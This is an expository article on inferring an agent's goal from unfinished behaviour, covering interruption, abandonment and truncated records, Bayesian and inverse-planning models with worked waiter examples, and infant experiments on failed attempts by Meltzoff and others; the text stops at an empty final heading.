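# Inferring an agent's goal from unfinished behaviour

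## What is there to infer from behaviour that is not finished?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to bring about from what it does. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Often the observer has to judge before the agent has finished, or after it has failed, broken off or given up, and so lacks the result that would normally help to identify the goal. Research on such cases centres on three questions. How should a method treat a course of action that stops early? Does what someone meant to do depend on how things turned out, as some philosophers and lawyers hold and others deny? How do the scoring models that engineers train on human behaviour and judgments differ from the way people judge whether someone meant to do something?

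A waiter carries a full tray out of the kitchen, walks down a corridor and stops in front of a closed door. Her immediate aim is presumably to open the door without dropping anything. Her final goal may be to set lunch on a table in the next room. She may also have a lasting preference, such as for this corridor over a shorter one with a step in it. That preference would reflect how she weighs speed, spilled soup and effort against each other, which a computer scientist would write down as a reward function. Someone who wants to hold the door for her needs to infer only her immediate aim, while someone building a robot to wait tables as she does needs to infer these trade-offs.

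What an observer knows about one layer also affects what they can infer about another. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), which presents a method for recognising goals, describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If the person sets off due east, an observer who knows only the map has no reason to favour either destination, but one who also knows the habit will favour the workplace.

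### Six kinds of unfinished

The waiter at the door may be in the middle of what she is doing. If so, more actions are coming, and the observer does best to consider several possible goals and revise them as she acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that, in ordinary grammar, "he is doing A" does not imply that he will succeed, or even get very far. If a car hits a man at his first step off the kerb, it is still true that he was crossing the road.

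Something external may also interrupt her. Suppose a fire alarm rings, and she puts the tray down and leaves. The alarm explains why she stopped, so her stopping is no evidence that she no longer wants lunch served, and the observer should expect her to return to the task.

Giving up can look much like being interrupted. Suppose she sets the tray on the floor and goes home. Her earlier steps remain good evidence of what she wanted then, but they no longer predict what she will do. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, built a formal account of intention around the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Such conditions help to distinguish giving up from interruption. She has grounds to drop the goal if she learns that the guests have left, whereas an alarm only postpones it.

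Recognising abandonment is hard enough that Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, treated it as a separate open problem. Agents also stray from the best plan for many other reasons, including indecision, poor planning and the pursuit of two goals at once, as Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi note in *A Plan Optimality Monitoring Approach to Detect Commitment Abandonment*. They define abandonment as a switch from a plan that achieves what the agent has undertaken to the actions of another plan. Read literally, this would include a waiter who finds the door locked and goes round by the garden, though she has given up only a route. Similarly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) describe a cook whose shop has run out of lasagne sheets and who may drive across town for them rather than pick another recipe. A test for abandonment therefore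 has to cover the goal as well as the plan.

An action can also fail. Suppose she pushes the door with her hip and the tray tips over. She didn't mean to spill soup on the carpet, so the observer has to infer her goal from her actions and set the result aside (psychologists have tested whether infants already do this). The kind of mistake also matters. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) uses a maze game in which an agent tries to collect a gem that may be behind locked doors. Some agents take a few wrong steps and correct themselves. Some don't plan far enough ahead and have to go back for a key, and some use up every key they can reach and can never get to the gem. After a mistake that the agent can repair, its later actions will still point towards the goal. But once the gem is permanently out of reach, no later action can bring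 the agent closer to it, and the observer has little beyond the earlier steps to go on.

In the two remaining cases, the behaviour looks unfinished because the record is incomplete. A camera that runs for thirty seconds may stop while the waiter is standing at the door. Computer scientists call this truncation, and use "termination" for an activity that reaches its real end. The film stops for reasons unrelated to the waiter, so the observer should infer nothing about her from its stopping. Recordings of fixed length are common. Elhadad and colleagues ran their demonstrations for a set number of steps, rather than ending them when the agent reached its goal, because two of their learning methods need demonstrations of fixed length. An observer should therefore treat the final frame of such a recording like any other.

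The record may also have gaps. For example, cameras might cover the kitchen and the dining room but not the corridor. The observer then has to reconstruct the missing steps in the middle, which is a different task from predicting the end. Pereira and colleagues assume there are no gaps, so if they see two actions of a ten-step plan, those are the first two. With gaps, the same two observations might be the second and ninth steps, and a ninth step usually narrows down the goal far more than a second.

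A film that ends with the waiter motionless at the door is compatible with nearly all of this. The observer therefore has to work out both what the behaviour was for and why it is incomplete. Often the clue is something outside the film, such as the length of the tape or the sound of an alarm.

### The same walk in numbers

The usual formal description breaks the walk into states and actions. A state is the relevant situation at one moment, such as where the waiter stands, whether the tray is full and whether the door is shut. An action takes her from one state to the next, and chance may affect which state that is. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a prefix is the part from the start up to now. A segment is any unbroken stretch of a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

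A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. Suppose the waiter receives a reward of −1 for each action and an additional 10 for setting the tray on the table. She takes three actions to get from the kitchen to the door, one to open it and two more to put the tray on the table. Her return, the sum of rewards along the whole trajectory, is 10 − 6 = 4. Many models also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ below 1, but this example omits discounting.

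The value of a state is the return she can expect from there on if she acts well. At the door, three actions remain, so the value is 10 − 3 = 7. If the film stops at the door and we add up only the rewards on it, the partial return is −3, which is worse than if she had never left the kitchen. That sum is correct, but it is a very poor guide to what she was doing because it leaves out the return of 7 that she can now expect after those three steps.

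People do not always take the best action, and the most common way to allow for that is to treat them as Boltzmann-rational. Such an agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward of the action plus the value of the state it leads to, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. At the door, $Q$ is 7 for opening it, 6 for standing still and 5 for stepping back. With $\beta = 1$, the waiter opens the door 67% of the time, stands still 24% of the time and steps back 9% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, she opens it 95% of the time. A moment's pause therefore counts somewhat against the lunch hypothesis but does not rule it out.

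A known weakness of this model is that it treats every error as a random slip, whereas many real errors come from the difficulty of planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) replaces the noisy actor with a planner that looks only a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. This planner better describes a waiter who forgot that the door opens towards her and now has no free hand.

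Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the description backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for good behaviour; IRL starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, states the task as recovering a reward function from a set of expert trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions up to some last step $T$. To make the search manageable, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

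$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where one feature might count spilled soup and another seconds elapsed, and IRL has to find the weights. In a well-known application which Arora and Doshi (2018) describe in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

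Behaviour never determines a unique reward function. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then as good as every other. Doubling all the waiter's rewards leaves her best course unchanged. Arora and Doshi say that adding a constant to every reward also leaves it unchanged. This is true if the activity goes on for ever or for a fixed number of steps, but not if it ends when she reaches the table. If we add 2 to the reward for every action, each step now earns her 1, so she does best to wander the corridor and never deliver lunch. What a reward function means therefore depends partly on whether and how a trajectory ends.

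IRL also typically requires full trajectories, as Elhadad and colleagues note, and Arora and Doshi's definition assumes that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly. Goal recognition can use a partial trajectory because it only has to pick, from a list of candidate goals, the one that best explains the actions so far.

### Goal, intention, desire and reward function

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as lunch being on the table. Holton and colleagues use the word for the agent's mental representation of that state. Both definitions distinguish the goal from the actions that lead to the outcome and from how much the outcome is worth.

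An intention is a commitment to doing something. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how English speakers choose between verbs such as "want" and "intend", and proposed that people distinguish the two in three ways. First, intentions are about one's own actions, so a waiter can intend to serve the soup hot but can only want the guests to like it. Second, intentions tend to result from deliberation, while desires tend to be inputs to it. Third, someone with an intention has decided to act, which others detect from early investments, from alternatives the person passes up, and from public announcements that would make backing out embarrassing. For example, a person who has already bought a concert ticket probably intends to go. These signs appear before the act is complete, so an observer can use them to infer an intention from unfinished behaviour.

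Malle and Knobe also consider a driver who decides to start her car without knowing that the alternator is broken. An onlooker who knows about the fault will still say that she intends to start the car, though he is certain she will fail. If she also knows about it, he will say only that she wishes she could start the car. On this analysis, intention depends on the agent's belief about her chances rather than her actual chances. The same applies to a waiter at a door that she does not know is locked.

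Desire is the loosest of these notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists wanting water, preferring mangoes to peaches and wishing never to have been born, and reports that philosophers dispute whether these are one kind of state. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential theory (1987), even the strongest desire is not an intention. Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that are still incomplete. The waiter has decided to serve lunch, but not yet which elbow she will use to open the door. Because she intends to serve lunch, she has to work out how to open the door, and she will not normally reconsider serving lunch to solve that problem.

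A reward function records how much each state or action is worth to an agent. It can hold many goals and preferences, but it doesn't record whether the agent has decided on one. A waiter who only maximised reward would stop delivering a tray as soon as another errand promised slightly more, but people are more persistent than that. As Holton and colleagues observe, modellers who fit human choices often add a separate term for this persistence, under names such as "stickiness" or "perseverance bias", and treat it as a nuisance. The term seems to represent something close to what Bratman calls intention.

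### Two meanings of "learned reward model"

Engineers use the phrase "learned reward model" for both a model of what a demonstrator wants and a model of what a judge approves of, and the two can easily differ. Applying IRL to film of fifty waiters at work gives an estimate of what those waiters care about. To model a judge's approval, engineers could show the head waiter pairs of clips, ask which is better, and fit a scoring rule that gives higher numbers to the clips he prefers, even if he has never waited tables himself. If the waiters cut through the bar to save time and he dislikes it, the short cut will score well under the model of the waiters and badly under the model of the head waiter.

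Learning from demonstrations and learning from a judge's ratings differ more when clips are unfinished. Suppose a clip ends when a waiter reaches a closed door. A model of the demonstrator may infer that reaching the door was her goal, unless its designer has allowed for truncation. A judge who watches the same clip may assume she will bring lunch and rate it highly, or rate it poorly because she hasn't brought any. Either way, he has inferred her goal before the model receives any data, and his rating does not record that inference.

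## How do people recognise the goal of a failed or interrupted act?

Adults recognise most failed attempts at once, which makes it hard to study how they do it. Someone who sees a waiter push at a door that won't open may be inferring what the waiter wants, or may just know what doors are for. Psychologists have therefore turned to infants, who know much less about what objects are for, and have given them toys they cannot have seen before. This line of work began with an experiment in Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995).

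### Trying and failing in front of an infant

Meltzoff divided forty 18-month-olds into four groups of ten and tested them with five toys he had built: a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, a box with a recessed buzzer and a stick to press it, a loop and a prong to hang it on, a string of beads and a cylinder to drop it into, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg. The first group watched an adult complete the act with each toy three times. The second watched him try and fail three times without showing disappointment in his face or voice. The loop, for example, fell to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. The third group watched him handle the toys for just as long without attempting the acts, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

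Children who had seen only failed attempts completed 4.0 of the five acts on average, against 3.8 for those who had seen the acts succeed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Children who had seen the toys handled in other ways completed 1.0, and those who had seen no demonstration completed 1.2. Eight of the ten children in the failure group completed the act with the first toy, so they were not learning the game from one toy to the next. Meltzoff also checked the videotapes for signs of trial and error and found none. After touching a toy, children in the failure group took 5.1 seconds on average to complete the act, against 4.0 seconds for children who had seen it done.

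Meltzoff arranged the adult's misses so that continuing the pattern of movement would not lead children to the goal. A stick that lands left of the button, then right of it, then above it might just as well land below it next. He also built a machine with two pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slid off the end, much as the adult's fingers did. Of thirty 18-month-olds who watched a person do this, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of thirty who watched the machine, although those children had watched just as closely and showed no fear of the machine.

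Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds apply a psychological framework to people but not to things. One machine and one toy are limited evidence for such a general claim, and infants may also find it harder to relate a pincer's movements to their own hands. When later researchers made toys move with no hand in sight, infants completed the acts about as often as after a person's failed attempt, which is hard to reconcile with the machine result.

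He was more careful about what the children attributed to the adult. They might have recognised a goal of the act, such as the loop being on the prong, without supposing that anything in the adult's mind was causing him to pursue it. He wrote that his data could not settle whether they had also inferred a mental cause. In particular, he doubted that children of this age think about what philosophers call prior intentions, the decisions people make before they start to move.

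### Minds, goals or objects

If the children did think about the adult's mind, they attributed to him an intention to hang up the loop, which they took to be why his hand kept going to the prong. Two rival accounts do not assume that the children attributed any intention to him.

The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", assuming that an agent pursues its goal in the most efficient way the situation allows. An infant who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation, such as a wall in the way, can then work out the third. She doesn't need any idea of what the agent believes or wants. In 1995, Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle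 kept jumping than when it went straight across, and researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. The infants had already seen the jump, but with the barrier gone it was no longer an efficient way to reach the larger circle.

Infants expect even a circle to move efficiently towards a goal, which contradicts Meltzoff's view that they attribute goals only to people. But a strict version of the teleological stance has trouble explaining how observers recognise failure. Suppose an adult tries to hang a loop on a prong and drops it on the table instead. Dropping the loop is the most efficient way to get it there, so an observer who assumed perfect efficiency would conclude that the adult had succeeded. To recognise a failed attempt, the observer has to allow for clumsiness, much as a Boltzmann-rational model allows for errors.

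The other rival explanation also leaves out goals. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, argued that the infants may have learned only about the toys and nothing about the adult. In what psychologists call emulation, an observer learns what objects can do, or what result they can yield, and then gets that result in her own way. Failed attempts provide a lot of this information. When Meltzoff's adult failed with the beads, they crossed the rim of the cylinder before they fell, but when he handled them for the comparison group, they fell to the table without touching the cylinder. The failed attempt therefore also drew attention to the parts that fit together, an effect known as stimulus enhancement.

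To test this, Huang and colleagues ran two experiments with replicas of Meltzoff's toys, each with four groups of ten infants. In one new condition, the infants saw the toy for ten seconds before the experimenter did the act and the result for ten seconds afterwards. A screen hid the act itself, so they never saw anyone handle the toy. In the other, the experimenter held the parts close together without joining them, for example with the loop a centimetre from the prong, and after ten seconds put the loop back. He held the dumbbell still, because the act for that toy is to pull it apart. The table gives the share of acts that infants completed within 20 seconds.

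| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempt | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Start and result, no action | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Other handling | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Neither new condition differed significantly from the failed attempt, so infants apparently did about as well without seeing anyone try. Huang and colleagues also recorded what each infant did first. After seeing the completed act, infants in the two experiments went straight to it on 60% and 62% of trials, but after a failed attempt they did so on only 32% and 24%. The researchers argued that if the infants had understood what the adult meant to do, they should have done it at once instead of exploring the toy first.

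These results weaken Meltzoff's interpretation but do not establish the alternative. With only ten infants in a group, finding no significant difference between two conditions is poor evidence that they are equal. In the first experiment, infants who saw the failed attempt completed significantly more acts than those who saw other handling, while infants who saw only the start and the result did not. Infants who saw the result also had information that the failure group never got, so the two groups may have reached similar scores in different ways. An adult who holds a loop just short of a prong for ten seconds also looks rather like someone interrupted by a thought. Huang and colleagues showed each such display only once because repetition might have made it look like a series of failures, but an infant may need to see only one interrupted act to guess the goal. Infants' first actions may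 not show whether they understood the goal either, because an infant who has seen only ways of missing can know what the adult wanted without knowing how to do it.

The two teams also disagree about what infants copy. Nine of the ten children in Meltzoff's other-handling group imitated at least one of the adult's pointless movements. He took this to show that the children in the failure group could have copied the misses but instead did what the adult intended. In Huang and colleagues' comparable group, infants copied such movements on only 6% of first actions. If infants rarely copy movements that don't suit the toy, the fact that they ignored the misses is weak evidence of how they understood the adult.

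Each comparison in these experiments therefore helps distinguish between a different pair of explanations. Giving infants the toys without a demonstration shows what they do with the toys when the adult contributes nothing. Having the adult handle the toys in other ways tests whether infants respond to the content of the demonstration or are interested in anything an adult has touched. The pincer machine tests whether the path of the movement is enough without a person. Showing only the result tests whether infants learn about the objects or attribute a goal, and holding the parts close together tests whether they attribute a goal or are influenced by stimulus enhancement. None of these comparisons distinguishes attributing an intention from the teleological stance, because the adult is never mistaken about the toys. An observer who considers only the adult's goal and the actual situation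 will expect the same behaviour as one who also considers the adult's beliefs.

### The same result for different reasons

Other experiments hold the outcome constant and vary the reason for it. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* by Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), a human failed to give food to chimpanzees, either because he would not or because he could not. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station sooner when he was unwilling. They got no food in either case, so they must have been responding to something in his behaviour. They may have recognised his goal, or they may have reacted to movements that tend to come before food in their experience. Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) ran a similar test with infants, using toys. From nine months, infants were more impatient with an adult who kept a toy back than with one who tried to hand it over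 and failed, but six-month-olds showed no difference.

Studies of helping can also keep the result the same while the adult's goal differs. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave twenty-four 18-month-olds several chances to help an adult. In one task, he dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success; in the control version, he threw it down on purpose. The peg ended up on the floor both times, but the children handed it back much more readily when he had dropped it. Twenty-two of the twenty-four helped at least once across the series. A simple interest in the object is a less likely explanation here, because the child has to give the object up, but she may still be responding to the outstretched arm.

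A spoken cue can also mark a result as unintended. In 1998 Malinda Carpenter and colleagues showed infants of 14 to 18 months pairs of actions on a toy. The adult said "There!" after one action and "Whoops!" after the other, and the infants copied nearly twice as many of the "There!" actions. Both kinds of action were equally visible and easy to copy, so emulation does not readily explain the preference. However, the infants might have learned only that "Whoops" is a signal to ignore something, which would not require them to understand that the action was an accident.

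A failed attempt can help infants understand a successful one. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with seventy 16-month-olds. Infants of this age do not spontaneously fetch a distant toy with a rake that lies beside it. Watching an adult use the rake did not help on its own. Another group saw her reach towards the toy and say "I can't get it" before she used the rake. These infants then used the rake in connection with the toy significantly more often than any other group.

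The researchers included two more groups to rule out simpler causes. In one, a hidden magnet made the toy move, which drew attention to it without showing that anyone wanted it. In the other, the adult stretched her arm towards an empty spot, which repeated the movement without the goal. Neither condition helped. These controls are better matched than Meltzoff's other-handling condition because each removes one ingredient of the failed reach. Fagard and colleagues acknowledge that the result still fits both the teleological stance and a mental-state account.

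Studies that measure how long infants look at a scene suggest that infants begin to understand failed actions before their first birthday, though findings differ on the age. In 2009 Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman reported that infants of 10 and 12 months understood a reach that fell short of an object as directed at that object, while 8-month-olds understood only successful reaches. In the same year Kiley Hamlin, George Newman and Karen Wynn reported that 8-month-olds could infer a goal that an adult had not achieved. The tasks differed, and infants may well understand some failed actions before others.

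### What has held up

Other laboratories have reproduced the main result at 18 months. *Re-enacting intended acts* (Bellagamba and Tomasello, 1999) found it in 18-month-olds but not in 12-month-olds, who seldom completed the acts they had seen fail. According to Huang and colleagues, the 18-month-olds in that study completed 72% of the acts after seeing failed attempts and 84% after seeing successful ones. The 12-month-olds' result does not necessarily contradict the looking studies, since an infant may recognise a goal before she can plan and carry out the action herself.

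Huang and colleagues replicated the comparison with other handling in their first experiment, but infants completed the acts after failed attempts at rates well below the earlier ones. They suggest that stricter scoring, which counted near misses separately, accounts for part of the gap. The effect also seems to depend on a live demonstration. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* (Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues, 2012), neither 18-month-olds nor 24-month-olds often completed the acts after seeing the failures on video. The toys moved on screen much as they do on a table, so an explanation based on the objects alone also has to assume that infants learn less from a screen, and one based on intentions needs a similar assumption.

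Hamlin and colleagues (2007) showed infants a character that tried to climb a hill and slid back, while one figure pushed it up and another pushed it down. Afterwards, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, failed to replicate this result. They used animations from Hamlin's laboratory and her advice on procedure, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. This casts doubt on whether infants reliably prefer helpers, but it does not show that they missed the climber's goal, because an infant could understand the goal without preferring either figure.

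To test whether observers use the teleological stance or attribute mental states, an experimenter needs an agent who is wrong about the situation. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) showed two-year-olds a woman who saw a ball go into one of two boxes and then turned away while a puppet removed it. Most of the twenty children in the analysis looked first towards where she would wrongly expect to find the ball. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), a team that included two of the original researchers, tested 160 children. Of the 49 who met the criteria for the analysis, 22 looked to the correct side.

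Even on an earlier trial, in which the woman knew where the ball was, only 49 of 90 children correctly anticipated her reach. The method therefore doesn't reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, even when no false belief is involved. This doesn't affect Meltzoff's result, since nobody in his experiment had a false belief. But one of the main pieces of evidence that very young children consider more than goals and constraints is no longer convincing.

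### What the observer sees besides states

If we recorded only the condition of each toy after each action, the record of the failed dumbbell demonstration would read "in one piece" three times, just as if the adult had never touched it. The only evidence of his goal is his pulling. Meltzoff thought the visible effort might make this the easiest of the five failures to understand, and 80% of the children who saw it pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 20% of those who saw no demonstration. A full record of the adult's movements would include the outward jerk of his arm, but an observer also judges how hard he is pulling.

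Repeated attempts also help people recognise the goal. If someone drops a loop to the left of a prong, he may have wanted it there. If he then picks it up, drops it to the right and picks it up again, it is much more likely that he wanted it in neither place. The misses also fall on different sides of the prong, which suggests that the target is between them. A record that notes only "loop on table", or that starts at the third attempt, omits both clues.

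Meltzoff, and Huang and colleagues, deliberately withheld expressions of failure, so infants can evidently recognise a goal without them. Outside the laboratory, a frown or a "Whoops" often shows whether a result was intended. Gaze can show where an agent is heading before it gets there. Hamlin argued in 2015 that infants preferred the helper on the hill only if the climber's eyes pointed towards the top. Schlingloff and colleagues used an animation with eyes of this kind and found no preference, so Hamlin's claim needs more support.

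Observers can infer different goals from the same action depending on what constrains the agent. In 2002 Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the rest used their hands. The infants seem to have treated using the forehead as part of what she was trying to do when her hands were free, and as a workaround when they were occupied. Similarly, an observer who sees a waiter push a door with her hip should consider the tray in her hands before concluding that she likes to open doors that way.

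## How is a goal computed from the first steps towards it?

For each possible goal, most methods of goal recognition calculate how much effort the agent has wasted if it is pursuing that goal. The less waste a goal implies, the more probable it is.

Suppose the waiter is standing at a counter in the middle of a dining room, and customers at two tables are waiting for lunch. She moves one floor tile at a time, never diagonally, and each step takes one unit of effort. Both tables are seven tiles ahead, with table A three tiles to the right and table B three to the left, so each is ten steps away. She takes three steps forward and one to the right. Table A is now six steps away and table B is eight.

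The excess cost of a goal is the cost so far, plus the lowest remaining cost to that goal, minus the lowest cost to it from the start. For table A this is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0, so she has wasted nothing. For table B it is 4 + 8 − 10 = 2, because her step to the right took her away from B and she would have to undo it.

### From wasted steps to probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal $g$ after the observer has seen a prefix:

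$$P(g \mid \text{prefix}) \propto P(g)\,P(\text{prefix} \mid g)$$

The first factor is the prior, which is how probable the goal was before she moved. The second is how probable these steps would be if she had that goal. To find it, we can assume she is Boltzmann-rational. Let $d_g(s)$ be the least effort needed to reach $g$ from state $s$. A step from $s$ to $s'$ that takes effort $c$ wastes $c + d_g(s') - d_g(s)$, which is zero if the step lies on a route of least effort. She takes that step with probability roughly $e^{-\beta[c + d_g(s') - d_g(s)]}$, where a larger $\beta$ again means fewer mistakes.

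To get the probability of the whole prefix, we multiply the probabilities of its steps, which means adding up the exponents. Each intermediate distance then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain:

$$P(g \mid \text{prefix}) \propto P(g)\,e^{-\beta\,[\,C + d_g(s_t) - d_g(s_0)\,]}$$

$C$ is the total cost so far, $s_0$ is where she started and $s_t$ is where she is now. The term in square brackets is the excess cost.

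With $\beta = 1$, the waiter's four steps get a weight of $e^0 = 1$ under table A and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ under table B. If both tables were equally likely at the start, the probability of A is now 1 / 1.14, or 0.88. If A's prior is only 0.2, because its guests usually fetch their own food, the probability of A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.14), or 0.65, so one revealing step has narrowly outweighed prior odds of four to one against A.

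The result also depends on how careful we think she is. With the same prior of 0.2, the probability of A is 0.99 if $\beta$ is 3 but 0.40 if $\beta$ is 0.5, so an observer who thinks she navigates poorly should still consider table B more likely.

The number of steps she has taken so far is the same whichever goal she has, so it cancels when we compare goals. The comparison then depends only on how much closer she has come to each one. If she had walked in a small circle before setting off, she would have wasted the same number of steps whichever goal she had, and the probabilities would not change.

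The formula is approximate because it ignores ties, whereas an exact calculation counts every route. From the counter, a step forward and a step to the right are equally good ways to start towards A, so if A is her goal, the probability of her first step has to be divided between them. This matters when one goal has many equally short routes and another has only one, because following the only route to a goal is stronger evidence for that goal.

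### Do people judge this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared calculations of this kind with people's guesses. They called the approach inverse planning because it runs a model of an agent's planning backwards, from actions to goals. They built on Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance, which leaves out the agent's beliefs, so their models assumed that the agent knew its surroundings perfectly.

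Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some versions it had a gap. The animation paused partway, and each person chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. The experiment used 99 of these unfinished paths.

Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners. When the wall was solid, the alien had to go round the top of it to reach either goal, and people rated A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, the alien could have reached B sooner by going through it. People who saw it go round the top instead rated B much less likely, although its movements were the same as with the solid wall. The formula accounts for this through the starting distance. The gap shortens the route from the start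 to B, so an alien heading for B would waste more movement by going round the top.

The researchers compared four models. In the first, the alien kept one goal throughout, as in the prefix formula. In the second, it could change goals along the way, and in the third, it could visit a subgoal first. The fourth was a heuristic based only on the latest step, which predicted whichever goal the alien had just moved towards. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings. It also includes a second experiment, in which another sixteen people saw a longer path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on it.

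| Model | Judging at a pause | Judging an earlier point afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The fixed-goal model did worst in both experiments. If the alien heads for A and then turns towards B, this model can only treat the turn as a mistake, so it needs a low $\beta$ and responds slowly to new evidence. People switched their guess to B at once. They seem to have assumed that goals usually persist but sometimes change, which gives recent steps more weight without discarding the earlier ones. A practical recogniser should probably make the same assumption.

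Even the heuristic scored 0.96, so a high correlation is weak evidence here. On most paths, the latest step and the whole path point to the same goal. The heuristic and the other models differed when the alien went round a wall with a gap and then took steps that suited A and B equally. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The three models that used the whole path also gave A a higher rating, but the heuristic rated A and B about equal.

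In the second experiment, people's answers about the alien's goal varied along its path, so they did not simply assume that it had been heading for its last apparent destination all along. A model with a single fixed goal cannot reproduce this variation. However, the instructions mentioned that the scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have encouraged people to suppose that the aliens changed their minds.

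Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, raise two further concerns about studies like this one. Researchers usually design the paths by hand, and they often choose the model's parameters to maximise the correlation with people's ratings. Baker and colleagues checked their models on resampled data to guard against overfitting, but this does not show that the same parameters would work in a different setting. Pöppel and Kopp instead recorded people steering through mazes, who sometimes did not know which exit was right. A model that considered every possible mental state at once needed a lot of computation and was not always accurate. Switching between simpler models took less computation and predicted people's movements better.

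### Using planners and taxi records

The formula requires the lowest cost of reaching each goal, which is easy to find on a tiled floor but hard in most tasks. Earlier recognition systems avoided this problem by storing a library of plans and looking for one that matched the observed behaviour. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed that ordinary planning software could replace the library. Given a description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

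By Ramírez and Geffner's definition, a goal explains the observations if some optimal plan for it contains them. Table A passes this test because the waiter can take those four steps and still arrive in ten. Table B fails because every route to it that includes those steps takes at least twelve. If she was in fact heading for B and stepped round a chair, the rule permanently eliminates her true goal. Computing the exact set of goals is slow, but Ramírez and Geffner found that faster planners, which don't guarantee optimal plans, approximated it well.

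A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner replaced this test with probabilities. For each goal, they ran a planner twice to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. They converted the difference in cost into a likelihood with an S-shaped curve. For table A, both plans cost 10, so the difference is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. For table B, the plan with the observed actions costs 12 and the plan without them costs 10, so with $\beta = 1$ the likelihood is 0.12. With equal priors, the probability of A is 0.81.

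That is a little lower than the 0.88 from the prefix formula because this method compares the observed steps with the best plan that leaves them out, while the prefix formula compares them with the best plan of any kind. If the furniture made every other route to A take 14 steps, the likelihood under A would rise to 0.98 and the probability of A to 0.89, since someone going to A would almost have to walk this way. The method also works when the observed actions are scattered through the plan rather than all at the start. It assumes that every action has a predictable effect and that both the agent and the observer know the full situation.

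In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied similar reasoning to real journeys. They used location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn what the drivers cared about, such as the type of road and the number of turns (this is inverse reinforcement learning). They could then score every possible route by the drivers' preferences, so the best route was not necessarily the shortest. To predict a taxi's destination, they gave each route a weight that grew exponentially with its score. For each possible destination, they added up the weights of all routes there from the taxi's current position, divided by the same sum from the start of the journey, and multiplied by the destination's prior probability. This is the prefix formula with every route counted, so it handles ties properly.

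In one example, a taxi with five possible destinations had driven west. The three destinations in the east became very improbable, since driving west is a poor way to reach them. The route fit both western destinations about equally well, so their probabilities depended mainly on how often people went to each. The first steps can therefore rule out most of the candidates without helping to distinguish between the rest.

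### Prefixes that give nothing away

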